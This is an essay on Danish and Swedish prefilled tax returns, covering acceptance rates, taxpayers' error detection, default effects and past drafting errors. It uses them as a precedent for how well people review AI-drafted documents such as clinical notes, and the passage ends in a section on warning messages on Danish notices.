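# Prefilled tax returns in Denmark and Sweden as a precedent for human sign-off on AI-drafted work

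## How do prefilled tax returns work in Denmark and Sweden?

A prefilled tax return is a return or assessment that the tax authority completes from data it already holds and sends to the taxpayer to check. Denmark introduced one in 1988 and Sweden in 1995, and both countries now send one to almost every individual taxpayer. The taxpayer corrects any wrong figures, adds whatever is missing and accepts the result.

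Professionals who work with AI are often in a similar position. A language model drafts a medical note, a contract or some computer code, and a person reads the draft, corrects it where necessary and signs it. This signature is a sign-off, meaning a person's explicit approval of a draft, after which the draft takes effect in that person's name or on their responsibility. Danes and Swedes have received completed drafts of their tax returns every spring for three decades or more. Whether their record predicts how well people will review AI drafts depends on what the taxpayers are required to do, which differs between the two countries.

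### Where the figures come from

In most countries, employers, banks, pension companies and other bodies send the tax authority data on a person's income or deductions, known as third-party reports. Traditionally, the taxpayer fills in a return from her own papers and officials later compare it with these reports, a process that can take three years. Danish and Swedish officials described a different approach for the OECD study *Third Party Reporting Arrangements and Pre-filled Tax Returns* (2008). Their authorities first fill in the return using the reports, then ask the taxpayer whether it is right.

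Employers report wages and fringe benefits, such as company cars, to the tax authority. Banks report interest earned and mortgage interest paid, pension funds report contributions, and trade unions report membership fees. Every report carries the citizen's identification number, so a computer can match it to the right person. In 2006 the Danish authority received 67 million reports on 4.6 million taxpayers and the Swedish authority 80 million on 7.2 million, or about 15 and 11 reports per person. More than 99% arrived electronically. Software and staff screen the reports for duplicates, wrong identification numbers and odd amounts before the figures go into the draft returns.

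The reporting does not cover income from self-employment or rental property, and it only partly covers sales of houses and shares. The tax authority usually learns of the sale and its price, but it cannot work out the taxable gain from the price alone, so it flags the sale and leaves the taxpayer to calculate the gain.

The prefilled form came at the end of a long effort to make returns shorter. Denmark had required every taxpayer to file since 1946 and introduced a simplified return in 1982. Sweden had required filing since 1903 and simplified its return in 1987. Danish officials told the OECD that they considered electronic filing only the second-best solution. They wanted the data to be complete already, so that most citizens would not have to worry about a tax return at all, and on their view the citizen's check was therefore a temporary measure.

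### One filing cycle, in 2026

In January 2026, Danish employers, banks and other reporting bodies sent the tax administration their data for the 2025 income year. In February the administration assembled the data and calculated everyone's tax. The resulting tax assessment notice (*årsopgørelse*) officially appeared in the online system on 23 March. Citizens then had until 20 May to change it, an extension of the usual 1 May deadline. People who run a business file a longer return, due on 1 July. This timetable comes from *Your tax assessment notice is ready*, a page on the tax administration's website, Skat.dk.

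Refunds began on 24 April, nearly four weeks before the deadline for changes. The Danish Tax Agency, Skattestyrelsen (2026), reported that 4 million people had overpaid during the year by a total of 26.7 billion kroner, an average of about 6,700 kroner each. Just under 800,000 had paid too little and could avoid an interest surcharge by paying before July. If the agency knows that a person has sold securities but has no figure for the gain or loss, it holds back the refund until the figure arrives or the deadline passes, as it explained a year earlier in Skattestyrelsen's *Årsopgørelsen for 2024 åbner den 24. marts 2025* (2025).

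Sweden's cycle runs on a similar calendar. Employers and pension payers now report wages and withheld tax every month, while banks and lenders still send statements about each person. Skatteverket, the Swedish Tax Agency, sent drafts to people with a digital mailbox between 2 and 6 March, and paper copies reached everyone else by 15 April. Filing opened on 17 March and closed on 4 May, according to the agency's list of dates, *Viktiga datum för deklarationen 2026* (2026). Taxpayers can approve the draft online, by text message, by phone or by signing and posting the paper form.

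Sweden's refund dates give people a reason to approve their returns unchanged, which matters for any comparison with AI drafts. Swedes who approved digitally by 31 March, without changing or adding anything, got their money between 7 and 10 April. Those who filed later, or who made a change, waited until 9–12 June if they met the May deadline. An unchanged return presumably needs less processing, so the agency can settle it sooner. But someone who notices a small missing deduction in March and claims it waits two months longer for her whole refund.

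Swedish taxpayers can approve a draft by text message or phone only if they make no changes. They identify themselves with codes that come with the draft, but people who have something to add might not get codes, according to Skatteverket's FAQ page, *Svar på vanliga frågor*. If the agency receives a new figure after producing the draft, the codes stop working by text and phone, and the taxpayer has to log in, where she will see the current version. This prevents her from approving an out-of-date draft by text message, but it doesn't ensure that she reads the new one.

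### Silence in Denmark, approval in Sweden

In both countries the prefilled figures are the default, meaning they apply if the taxpayer changes nothing, but only Sweden requires her to approve them. Denmark has had silent acceptance since 1988, so the authority treats a taxpayer who does not respond as having accepted the figures. She need not sign anything or log in. A Swedish taxpayer who agrees with every figure must still approve the return for it to count as filed. If she doesn't, she risks a late fee of 1,250 kronor, then a second fee after three months and a third after five.

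Sweden has considered the Danish rule more than once. *Tyst godkännande* ("silent acceptance"), a 2006 report by the government inquiry Skatteförfarandeutredningen, proposed that Sweden follow Denmark and Finland. Its arguments were mostly about cost and convenience. A paper return cost the tax agency about 20 kronor to handle and an electronic one about 5, and silent acceptance would leave the agency with at least 3.3 million fewer returns to handle each year. The agency could also stop chasing and fining people for failing to confirm figures it already had.

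Earlier governments had rejected much the same argument, for reasons that had little to do with administration. When ministers were designing the prefilled form in 1992, the tax authority at the time suggested letting taxpayers accept it by doing nothing. The responsible minister replied that taxpayers must feel they personally stand behind the figures, including those the authority has filled in, and that signing and returning the form produces this feeling. He accepted that the extra paperwork was a drawback. In its 2001/02 bill, the government similarly cited citizens' sense of taking part and noted that some of the bodies it had consulted thought people feel more responsible when they have to sign.

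That is an empirical claim about how signing affects the person who signs, and neither side had much evidence. The inquiry's best evidence was two surveys. In 2006, interviewers asked 1,000 people whether they would still go through the figures as before if they no longer had to approve a correct return. Of these, 77% thought it very or fairly likely and 22% did not. In a similar survey a year earlier, 46% said they would check much more carefully without the duty to approve, and 9% said less carefully. The inquiry found this reassuring, although it conceded that whether people would behave that way was an open question. The surveys are still weak evidence, because people have an obvious reason to tell an interviewer that they would check their taxes, and someone who had never read her return could truthfully answer that she would go on as before.

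The inquiry considered abolishing the duty to file for people whose drafts were correct. It decided to keep the duty and change only how people fulfil it, because this made it clearer that taxpayers remained responsible for the figures. It said that, for most people, the duty to supply information had already become a duty to check and approve information the agency had. Danish taxpayers must also check their assessments, even though silence counts as acceptance. Anyone who knowingly fails to correct an assessment that is too low can face a penalty.

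Sweden did not adopt the proposal. Ten years later, the Social Democrat Håkansson was still asking for it in *Tyst godkännande av deklarationer*, a motion to the Swedish parliament in its 2016/17 session, and in 2026 Skatteverket still required active approval. The one small exception is that when a reporting body changes a figure and the agency notifies the taxpayer, she does not have to do anything if the new figure is right, and the agency taxes her on it.

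### What the citizen still has to add

According to Skattestyrelsen, the Danish tax agency, about 92% of the information on Danish notices for 2023 came from third parties. Every notice used to show around 66 fields, most of them irrelevant to most people. Since the notice for 2019, people with simple tax affairs have received a tailored version, typically with about 12 fields. The agency says the shorter notice is easier to take in and reduces the risk of error and cheating. But people might also be more likely to forget unusual income if there is no field to remind them of it.

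The remaining gaps are mainly things that employers and banks don't know. Skat.dk's *Tax assessment notice (årsopgørelse)* asks Danes to check their deductions for cleaning, gardening and other household services, and for travel if they live more than 12 kilometres from work. Commuting used to be the main reason Danes altered their returns, so in 2006 the authority began to calculate the deduction from home and workplace addresses. But in 2025 the agency told citizens to enter it and some other items themselves. Addresses give the distance, but the deduction does not apply to days when a person worked from home, took a holiday or was ill. About 1.2 million people reported a commuting deduction for 2023.

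Swedes likewise enter their own travel costs, which are deductible only above 11,000 kronor a year, and report sales of homes and securities in attachments. According to Skatteverket's *Inkomstdeklaration 1*, the agency includes the right attachment in the online return and fills in some of the details. The software then does the sums and shows how each change affects the tax.

Skatteverket tells taxpayers who find an error in a prefilled amount to first ask the employer or bank that reported it for a correction. If none comes, they should change the figure in the return themselves. Some online tax forms, however, have locked fields, where the taxpayer can see the prefilled amount but cannot change it. Locked fields complicate the statistics, because an unchanged figure in one is not evidence that the taxpayer agreed with it.

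### Accepting, noticing and getting it right

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with two invented cases. In the first, a carpenter in Aarhus opens his assessment notice. His employer has reported one month's wages twice, and the notice contains no deduction for his long drive to work. In the second, a doctor opens a note an AI system drafted from a recording of her last consultation. It lists a penicillin allergy the patient does not have and leaves out a new blood-pressure tablet the patient mentioned. By default, the carpenter will pay tax on a month's wages he never earned, and the patient's medical record will include the false allergy and omit the tablet.

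A commission error is accepting something wrong in the draft, as when the carpenter lets the doubled wages stand or the doctor leaves the allergy in. An omission error is failing to notice that the draft leaves something out, such as the travel deduction or the tablet. Omission errors are probably harder to avoid by reading, since the reader has to remember the missing item or find it in other papers. Much of what Danish and Swedish taxpayers have to do is check for missing items.

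Rubber-stamping means approving a draft without checking it well enough to catch errors one could have noticed. The carpenter does it if he looks at the size of his refund and closes the page. In *Mange har endnu ikke set deres årsopgørelse for 2025*, an article for the audit firm BDO, Rubien (2026) complains that far too many Danes do this or never open the notice, although an audit firm has some interest in saying so. The doctor does it if she signs twenty notes in a minute at the end of her shift. If the carpenter's payslips contained the same mistake as the employer's report, missing it would not be rubber-stamping, because a conscientious comparison would not have revealed it.

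Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, and it can affect even people who check. Suppose the carpenter sees that the notice disagrees with his payslips and concludes that the tax authority's computer must be right, or the doctor remembers the patient saying he had no allergies and decides that she must have misheard.

Researchers can measure reviewing in two ways that are easy to confuse. The acceptance rate is the share of drafts that people approve without changes, whether the drafts are right or wrong. It was around 72% for the 2006 Danish returns, and it is 90% for a doctor who signs 90 of 100 AI notes unchanged. The error detection rate is the share of wrong drafts, or of errors in drafts, that the reviewer notices. It is 50% for a carpenter who spots the doubled wages in his notice but misses the deduction, and 0% for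 a doctor who misses both the allergy and the missing tablet.

A little algebra shows why the acceptance rate says so little by itself. Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain an error and *d* the share of those wrong drafts that reviewers notice. Assume that reviewers fix whatever they notice and leave correct drafts alone. Then:

- the acceptance rate is 1 − *ed*
- the share of finished documents that are right is 1 − *e*(1 − *d*)

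A 90% acceptance rate could mean that 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers notice all of them, so every finished document is right. It could also mean that half the drafts are wrong and reviewers notice a fifth of those, so only 60% of the finished documents are right. Real reviewers don't always behave as the assumption requires. They sometimes change a correct figure to a wrong one, and a taxpayer who notices that some income is missing may decide not to report it, so a count of corrections understates what people noticed.

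The tax precedent might therefore support any of three predictions about AI drafts: that people will accept them, that people will catch their errors, or that the finished work will be accurate. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another. Tax returns might be accurate simply because employers and banks report accurately and the tax authority runs its own checks, while taxpayers' review adds almost nothing. If 2 in 100 tax drafts are wrong and taxpayers accept them all without noticing the errors, 98% of the returns are right. If the same people accept AI drafts just as inattentively, and 20 in 100 of those are wrong, only 80% of the finished work is right.

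## How many people accept the draft unchanged?

Most Danes and Swedes leave the draft unchanged, but the exact share depends on what counts as a change. The OECD study put it at about 72% of Danish and 60–65% of Swedish returns in 2006. In the study's table, these are returns without adjustments, but in its text they are returns that taxpayers could accept as complete. The share left unadjusted would equal the share that was complete only if taxpayers corrected every draft that needed it.

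### The newest figures

In Sweden, at least 53% of prefilled returns went through unchanged in 2025, according to the newest statistics. Skatteverket sent out 8.39 million prefilled returns that year, and 4.45 million people received their final tax notice in April. Skatteverket reserves April notices for returns approved digitally and unchanged by the end of March.

The true share must be higher, because some people who changed nothing had to wait for a later notice. They approved in April or May, filed on paper (as 7% of Swedes did), or approved in time but had a return that the agency held back to check something. The agency sent another 3.7 million notices in June but doesn't say how many of those returns had changes. A few people may have approved in March and asked for a correction afterwards, which would make 53% slightly too high. But staff decided only about 78,000 requests for reassessment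 from individual taxpayers that year, less than 1% of the number of returns.

The share of returns that received April notices rose from 43% in 2023 to 52% in 2024. It seems unlikely that so many more people had nothing to correct just a year later, so timing may explain some of the increase. More people received the draft digitally, and therefore early. The cut-off date also varies. In one earlier year Skatteverket set it at 3 April, which gave people three more days to qualify.

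The Danish figures are harder to reconcile. Skattestyrelsen's *Bag om Danmarks største digitale begivenhed* (2019) reports that 15% of people changed their notice for the 2017 income year, so 85% did not. The agency's *Bag om årsopgørelsen 2019* (2020) puts the share who made no changes for 2018 at 80%. Its later press material uses a looser measure, the share of people with "no or very few" corrections. That share was almost three in four for 2022, according to *Årsopgørelsen for 2023* (2024), and Skattestyrelsen gave a similar figure of 75% for 2023. Someone who adds a single deduction has presumably made very few changes, so the share who made none must be below 75%.

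A reply to a parliamentary question suggests an even lower figure. In it, the tax agency stated that 1.6 million different people make changes to their notices (Bødskov and Houe, 2021, *SAU Alm.del*). There were about 4.6 million notices a year at the time, so about 35% of people changed theirs and 65% did not. The reply doesn't give the period the count covers. Danes can change a notice for up to three years (Skattestyrelsen, *Danskernes skattebetaling*, 2020), so a count made soon after the spring deadline would miss later changes.

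The commuting deduction offers a rough check on these numbers. For 2023, 1.2 million people claimed it, a quarter of everyone who got a notice. They could enter it in the spring, or beforehand in the preliminary assessment, a tax budget for the coming year. The English-language news site The Local reported that 317,000 people edited the deduction within three days of the notices opening in March 2024. If most of the others also entered it in the spring, the 85% figure is too high.

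In Denmark, probably between 65% and 85% of people accept the draft unchanged, and in Sweden at least 53% do. These ranges are too wide to show whether the share has risen or fallen since 2006.

### How long people look

People may leave a return unchanged after checking it carefully or without checking it at all. The most direct evidence on how closely people read their returns comes from Denmark, where the tax agency opened the 2024 notices on the evening of Friday 21 March 2025, before the official date. Over the next 53 hours, about 3 million people logged in, and their average visit lasted 1 minute and 10 seconds. The agency gave these figures to the audit firm BDO, which published them in Byg (2026), *Guide til en grundig gennemgang af årsopgørelsen for 2025*.

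Byg says this is enough time to see whether a refund is due, and perhaps to take a screenshot, but too little for a serious check. She recommends setting aside about an hour to compare the notice with last year's and with the preliminary assessment. She also suggests going through bank statements, which often show forgotten share sales and work trips.

BDO sells tax advice, so it may have a demanding idea of a proper check. Many Danes have little to check. Most can edit only between 3 and 12 fields, according to Skattestyrelsen, and many of the figures from employers and banks are in locked fields. A pensioner with one pension and no mortgage could perhaps read everything in a minute, but somebody who changed jobs, drove to work and sold shares would need longer.

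An average also doesn't show how much people differ. If everyone looked for 70 seconds, probably almost nobody would be checking fairly carefully. The average would also be 70 seconds if nine in ten people looked for 30 seconds and the tenth looked for a little over seven minutes, and that minority might be checking fairly carefully.

The 3 million may not all have been different people. The agency counts log-ins in its own press material, reporting 2.72 million in the opening weekend of 2019, about 3 million in 2023 and about 2.8 million in 2024. If the figure given to BDO is also a count of log-ins, someone who logged in three times is counted three times and spent three times as long on her notice as the average suggests. Byg presumes that some people also come back later in the spring, after the 53 hours, but thinks they are probably a minority.

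Quite a few people do more than look at the refund. The Local's *Årsopgørelse*, a report on one of these opening weekends, gives 2,787,706 log-ins and 748,925 changes, or more than one change per four log-ins. One person can make several changes, so these figures don't show what share of visitors edited something. They do suggest that many people arrive knowing what they want to add, type it in and leave. This works for claiming a commuting deduction, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the prefilled wages.

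Even with all these allowances, 70 seconds is very short. If a typical notice shows 12 fields, it leaves six seconds for each, and that includes the time it takes to find the notice and look at the result. I would be surprised if most visitors in that first weekend compared the figures with anything. <br>

The Swedish evidence comes from surveys. In March 2025 the polling firm Infostat asked 1,500 people to respond to statements about tax returns (*Det här gör vi med skatteåterbäringen 2025*, 2025). 54% said they had a good grasp of which deductions they could claim, and 37% said they did not. Only 40% usually knew what they would get back or owe before the tax details arrived, while 53% did not. Someone who expects a refund of 4,000 kronor and sees 14,000 has a reason to look for a mistake, even if she hadn't planned to read the rest. More than half of Swedes apparently have no expected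 figure to compare with the draft.

The same survey found that 17% usually need help with their return and 25% usually help someone else, so the person who approves a return isn't always the one who reads it. Infostat did not ask whether people go through the figures. The Swedish inquiry's 2006 survey came closer to measuring this, but it relied on people to say how careful they would be.

### What an edit costs

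In Sweden, even a small change to the draft rules out the April refund. Skatteverket's *Få skatteåterbäring* lists claiming a deduction and adding income as changes, and its *Datum för deklarationen 2026* lists submitting or removing an attachment. Someone who has to report the sale of a flat in an attachment therefore can't get a refund in April, however early they file. Skatteverket says this is because it may need to check an edited return again before paying.

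Waiting for a refund usually costs little. At 3% annual interest, a two-month delay on a refund of 10,000 kronor costs about 50 kronor, so any error that costs more than that is worth correcting. But people may not make this calculation. In the Infostat survey, 64% said they file as soon as they can to get any refund quickly, and a person who needs the money for rent may care a lot about having it in April.

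The incentive is most worrying when the error is in the taxpayer's favour. If the draft leaves out some income, correcting it raises the tax bill and delays the refund, so the only reasons to do it are honesty and the risk of a penalty.

The number of corrections the rule prevents is hard to estimate, because many of the people who approved by the end of March had nothing to change and would have approved early anyway. Denmark handles edits differently. More than 95% of the people who change their notice there get a new one automatically and at once, according to Bødskov and Houe. The rest waited 105 days on average between January 2018 and May 2021. But comparing the two countries wouldn't isolate the effect of the Swedish rule, because they also differ in what the drafts contain and whether people have to respond.

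A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note faces a similar trade-off if she can file it with one click but needs a minute of typing to correct it. Her acceptance rate would then partly reflect how busy she was.

### Why people keep defaults

People tend to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing, even when they get no reward for keeping it. Researchers usually give three explanations, all of which could apply to a tax return.

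One reason people accept the draft unchanged is effort. A Swede can approve a return by text message, but to change it she has to log in, find the right field and know the right amount. In Skatteverket's 2025 survey, 82% of respondents agreed that filing was easy, although the response rate was only 40%. Finding out whether the return needs a change is probably more work than making one. The taxpayer has to look for payslips and receipts before she knows whether the search will be worth it.

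Another explanation for accepting the draft unchanged is implied endorsement, in which people take the default as advice. A taxpayer may reasonably assume that the tax authority has better records than she does, since it got the figures from her employer and her bank.

The third is that the default becomes a reference point, and people judge alternatives as gains or losses from it. If the draft shows a refund of 6,000 kronor, the taxpayer may already think of that money as hers. Adding a forgotten source of income then feels like losing some of it, while claiming a forgotten deduction feels like a gain. People generally give less weight to a gain than to a loss of the same size.

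*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. On average, making an option the default increased how often people chose it by 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to roughly three quarters. The results varied a lot, and in two studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and a prefilled tax return is arguably both.

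Critics doubt averages like this one because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a different and larger collection of studies and found that the average effect almost disappeared once they corrected for this bias. But that collection covered many kinds of nudge, including reminders and information labels, and Maier and colleagues accepted that some nudges might still work. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.68, but a weaker reason to doubt that defaults have any effect.

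*Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) also provides evidence from Danes' real financial decisions. Using 41 million observations of savings in Denmark, it estimated that about 85% of people were passive savers. When employers automatically paid more into these people's pensions, they mostly didn't offset it by saving less elsewhere. They also didn't respond to changes in the tax subsidy for pension saving. The other 15% did respond, mainly by moving money between accounts, and they tended to be wealthier and more financially sophisticated.

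This makes it plausible that many Danes leave their tax notices alone out of passivity, but it doesn't show that they do. In a typical experiment on defaults, researchers compare people who got a default with people who didn't, so they can attribute any difference to the default. The tax authority gives everyone a default, and it picks figures it has good reason to think are right, so an attentive taxpayer would keep most of them too.

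### What an acceptance rate can hide

Rubber-stamping means approving a draft without checking it well enough to catch errors the reviewer could have noticed. The acceptance rate doesn't measure this because it also depends on how many drafts are correct. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are correct and *d* the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch. Assume again that reviewers fix what they catch and leave correct drafts alone. The acceptance rate is then 1 − (1 − *a*)*d*.

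Very different combinations of drafts and reviewers produce an acceptance rate of 98%:

| Drafts that are right (*a*) | Wrong drafts caught (*d*) | Acceptance rate | Finished documents that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 98% | 92% |
| 80% | 10% | 98% | 82% |
| 60% | 5% | 98% | 62% |

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are perfect, as in the first row, or miss 19 out of 20 wrong drafts, as in the last.

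The acceptance rate does limit how much review can have improved accuracy. In every row, review raised the share of correct documents by 2 percentage points, because people changed 2% of the drafts. If 80% of Danish notices went through unchanged, the taxpayers' review can't have raised the share of correct notices by more than 20 points. The gain was smaller if some of the edits were wrong or incomplete.

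The error detection rate also depends on how many returns were right in the end. After auditing random samples of wage earners and people on benefits, Skattestyrelsen judged that 92% had reported correctly for 2017. In the same year, 15% of people changed their notices. Taken at face value, these figures mean that 23% of the drafts were wrong to begin with, since people corrected 15% and another 8% were still wrong afterwards. Taxpayers would then have caught 15 out of every 23 wrong drafts, or about 65%. If 35% of people made changes, as the reply to parliament suggests, the same calculation gives 81%.

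Neither number is a believable error detection rate, because the agency's audits checked only what citizens had reported themselves and assumed that the figures from third parties were right. If an employer reported a month's wages twice and the taxpayer didn't notice, the audit would have counted her return as correct. The calculation therefore leaves out the errors people make by trusting a wrong figure in the draft. It also treats every edit as a successful correction, although the audits found errors in 15% of commuting deductions, which people enter themselves. To measure how often taxpayers catch a wrong prefilled figure, researchers would need drafts that they already know to be wrong.

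## Do taxpayers notice when the draft is wrong?

Denmark has several times sent out prefilled returns with widespread errors or gaps. Nobody recorded which drafts were wrong and who noticed, so these episodes can't replace an experiment. But they involve real money and ordinary people who didn't know their behaviour might later be studied. In each case, it also matters whom the error favoured.

### A commuting deduction for people who didn't commute

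In spring 2004, two years before the automatic calculation that Danish officials described to the OECD, the authorities sent about 100,000 people a return with the commuting deduction already filled in. They wanted to simplify the return and save time for the municipalities, which then handled much of the work on citizens' taxes. The state had cut the municipalities' funding by 13 million kroner to reflect the expected saving. Within two weeks, 25,000 people had complained to their municipality about the deduction, according to the news site DKNyt.

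Some of the errors were large. A person who worked at home, and so had no right to a deduction, got one of about 60,000 kroner. A tour guide who spent most of the year abroad got a deduction of 33,058 kroner. A long-distance lorry driver who didn't commute to his haulier got a deduction of 60,135 kroner, although he had received about 90,000 kroner in travel payments.

KL, the association of Danish municipalities, analysed the most common errors, and nearly all of them made the deduction too big. People who had been on parental leave in 2003 got a deduction for the whole year. So did people who were employed all year but worked only a few days of it. Others got the deduction although they had a company car or tax-free travel allowances. One common error could have made the deduction too big or too small. Some people worked at a local branch, but the authorities had measured the distance to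 the firm's head office.

Most of these errors lowered people's tax, so many of the complaints probably came from people who stood to gain from the mistake, although DKNyt gives no breakdown. They may have complained out of honesty, or because they expected, as KL did, that they would receive too large a refund and then have to pay the money back.

The share of people who noticed errors is unknown, because many of the 100,000 people who got the deduction may have had the right figure. If all 25,000 complaints concerned real errors, between 25,000 and 100,000 deductions were wrong, so between 25% and 100% of the people with a wrong figure complained within two weeks. If some people complained about correct figures, the share could be below 25%. KL also had an interest in the matter, since it was preparing an estimate of what the extra work would cost its members.

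Tens of thousands of people read the draft closely enough to object to a figure, so the episode rules out the view that practically nobody reads it. But this error was relatively easy to spot, because the deduction was new on the form and a person who works at home needs no documents to see that a commuting deduction of 60,000 kroner is absurd. An employer's report that overstated her wages by 2% would be much harder to spot.

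### Why Denmark stopped filling it in

The later, automatic version of the commuting deduction lasted until the 2019 income year. From 2020, about 360,000 people who were used to seeing the deduction on their notice had to enter it themselves. That was nearly a third of everyone who claimed it.

The automatic calculation of the commuting deduction relied on employers to tick a box in the monthly wage report when an employee worked somewhere other than the employer's address. The tax agency would then not calculate a deduction. Too many employers overlooked the box, and the agency feared that many employees were therefore getting a deduction that was too large, or that they had no right to, and leaving it uncorrected, knowingly or not. This account comes from *Slut med automatisk kørselsfradrag på årsopgørelsen* (2020), an article by the employers' association TEKNIQ on a draft order that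 the tax ministry had sent out for consultation. TEKNIQ adds that the alternative would have been to make employers report details such as the number of days each employee worked from home, which they presumably did not want to do.

The agency in effect judged that people can't be relied on to correct a draft in the state's favour. It preferred a blank field, even though Skattestyrelsen's own random audits for 2019 had found that 37% of those who entered the deduction themselves made errors. But the agency was describing a risk, and TEKNIQ doesn't report how many deductions were excessive or how many people corrected them, so this case doesn't provide an error detection rate either.

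Comparing claims before and after the change could help, but the change coincided with the pandemic. The total commuting deduction fell from 19.5 billion kroner in 2019 to 16.6 billion in 2020, and about 50,000 fewer people claimed it. Skattestyrelsen attributed the fall to people working from home or being on furlough. That surely explains much of it, since people made 18% more changes to the commuting field in their preliminary assessments in 2020 than in 2019, and they did so before they could have known what would be missing from the final notice.

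The figures still allow a rough check on how many people forgot. The average claim in 2019 was around 17,000 kroner, so the loss of 50,000 claimants explains only about 0.8 billion of the 2.9 billion kroner fall. Most of the fall came from people who still claimed but claimed less. This would happen if they had worked from home for part of the year, but also if they had replaced an inflated automatic figure with a correct one.

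Even if all 50,000 had forgotten to claim, and none had stopped because of the pandemic, they would be only 14% of the 360,000 who lost the automatic entry. The true number could be higher if new claimants replaced some of those who forgot. But about 1.2 million people claimed the deduction in 2023, slightly more than the 1.16 million in 2017, when the agency still filled it in for many of them. The two years aren't strictly comparable because more Danes had jobs in 2023, but there is no sign that people forgot this deduction in large numbers. It was worth thousands of kroner in tax to a typical commuter, the media wrote about it every spring, and most of those affected had seen it on earlier notices.

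### What people leave out

Until 2008, Danes had to enter their charitable donations on their tax returns themselves to get the deduction. Charities then began reporting donations to the tax authority, which filled in the deduction. In *The use of third-party information reporting for tax deductions*, Gillitzer and Skov (2018) found that the number of people with a charitable deduction about doubled and the total value rose by 15%. They attributed the rise to deductions that people had been entitled to but had not claimed. To check whether Danes had become more generous, they compared the tax data with donation records from the 25 largest charities.

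This comes closer to a detection rate than anything in the commuting episodes. The old draft was incomplete for everyone who had made a deductible gift, and only about half of them completed it. The share claimed was higher by value. If the value of claims rose by 15% once every gift was included, donors had previously claimed 100 out of every 115 kroner, or 87%. The average missing deduction was only about 15% as large as the average claimed one. Slides by Gillitzer and Skov from the same year put the average missing deduction at about 370 kroner, which would have saved the donor about 120 kroner in tax. The slides give a smaller rise in total value than the published figure, so the real average may have been higher, but the sums were small either way.

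Half is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of donors who noticed. Some must have known that the gift was missing and decided that 120 kroner wasn't worth the trouble. Others may not have known that gifts were deductible. The tax records can't separate these groups from people who never opened the notice.

The same people tended to leave gifts out every year. Among taxpayers who filed throughout 2006–2011, 293,000 had a charitable deduction in 2008, and 153,000 of them had claimed nothing in the previous two years. About two thirds of that group had a deduction in each of the next three years. These look like regular donors who had repeatedly failed to claim. People who had actively changed their tax withholding were about 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to have claimed. This resembles the split between active and passive savers that Chetty and colleagues found among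 Danes.

Professional auditors also overlooked most of the missing claims. The authority had audited a random sample of about 20,000 taxpayers for 2006, two years before the reform, but the auditors had not looked into the charitable deduction if the taxpayer had left the field empty. Among people who had claimed the deduction, they found that 7% had claimed too much and 1% too little, which made cheating look like the main problem. Omissions are easy to miss for experts who start from what is on the form, as they are for taxpayers.

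In Denmark the field had always been blank, so the reform shows how much people leave out but not whether the draft makes them leave out more. A Finnish reform in the mid-1990s provides evidence on that. Some taxpayers received partly prefilled returns and had to respond only if income information was wrong or missing, much like Danish silent acceptance, while the rest still had to complete a full return. *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance* (Kotakorpi and Laamanen, 2016) uses the rules for who got which return to estimate the effect of the prefilling itself.

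People's returns moved closer to the prefilled draft. The number of people claiming deductions that were not prefilled, such as travel to work, fell by more than a quarter, while claims for prefilled deductions, such as mortgage interest in 1997, rose somewhat. People also reported slightly less of the kinds of income that were not prefilled, but the reporting of wages, which were prefilled, did not change.

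Kotakorpi and Laamanen explain this with a model in which editing has a fixed cost. Let *Bᵢ* be what a taxpayer gains by adding item *i*, after subtracting the bother of working out that particular figure. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if she knows the item exists and 0 if she doesn't, and let *K* be the cost of getting started at all, which includes reading the instructions and understanding the form. Someone who can leave the draft alone without penalty will edit it only if

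Σ *sᵢBᵢ* > *K*,

where the sum covers the items worth adding. Suppose she could add four deductions that would each gain her 20 euros, and getting started costs her the equivalent of 100 euros in time and irritation. She leaves all four out, because 80 is less than 100. Her neighbour, who has to complete a full return, bears the starting cost whatever he does, so he claims all four. He might also come across a fifth deduction in the instructions that she will never hear about.

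The model fits a finding from Denmark. Gillitzer and Skov found that people who had entered another wage-earner deduction themselves were about 8 percentage points more likely to have claimed their charitable gifts too. Once they had started editing, adding one more figure took little extra effort. The same logic could apply to a doctor. If she writes the note herself, she has to go back over the consultation anyway and will probably remember the new blood-pressure tablet. If she is given a draft, she can sign it without going back over the consultation.

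In the Finnish study, however, prefilling had no measurable effect on people's total taxable income or the tax they paid. The unreported income and extra prefilled deductions seem to have roughly offset the lost deductions, but an unchanged total can hide errors in individual returns. It is also unclear whether all the lost claims were legitimate. Kotakorpi and Laamanen think changed opportunities for evasion might explain some of the pattern but are very unlikely to explain all of it. If people had no right to many of the missing deductions, the prefilled returns were more accurate because people left them alone.

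Nearly a million Swedes enter a commuting deduction, but about half of them make a mistake or aren't entitled to it. The most common mistake is claiming the cost of driving without saving the required two hours a day compared with public transport. *Ethnicity and tax filing behavior* (Bastani, Giebe and Miao, 2019) cites these figures from Skatteverket, the Swedish tax agency, but is itself about people who claim too little. It compares immigrants and natives who commute between Stockholm and Uppsala, about 70 kilometres apart, where a regular train commuter easily qualifies. Newly arrived immigrants claimed the deduction less often than natives with the same commute, while those who had been in Sweden longest claimed it more often than natives.

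In the Finnish model's terms, *sᵢ* is 0 for many of the newcomers. They could study the draft for an hour and find nothing wrong, because the empty field only looks like a mistake to someone who knows the rule.

### Warnings at the top of the notice

The Danish tax agency puts messages at the top of some assessment notices, including warnings that the taxpayer is about to lose money. Many people don't act on these warnings, even though they shouldn't need to know the rule when the agency has pointed out the error.

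The clearest case involves pensions. Danes can deduct payments into a *ratepension*, which pays out in instalments over a fixed period, up to a limit (63,100 kroner in 2024). Someone who pays in more gets no deduction for the excess and is taxed on it again when the pension pays out, for a combined tax of about 80% in the worst case. The agency puts a message about this on the notice. The saver can easily fix the problem by moving the excess to another type of pension or having it paid back tax-free, with no time limit.

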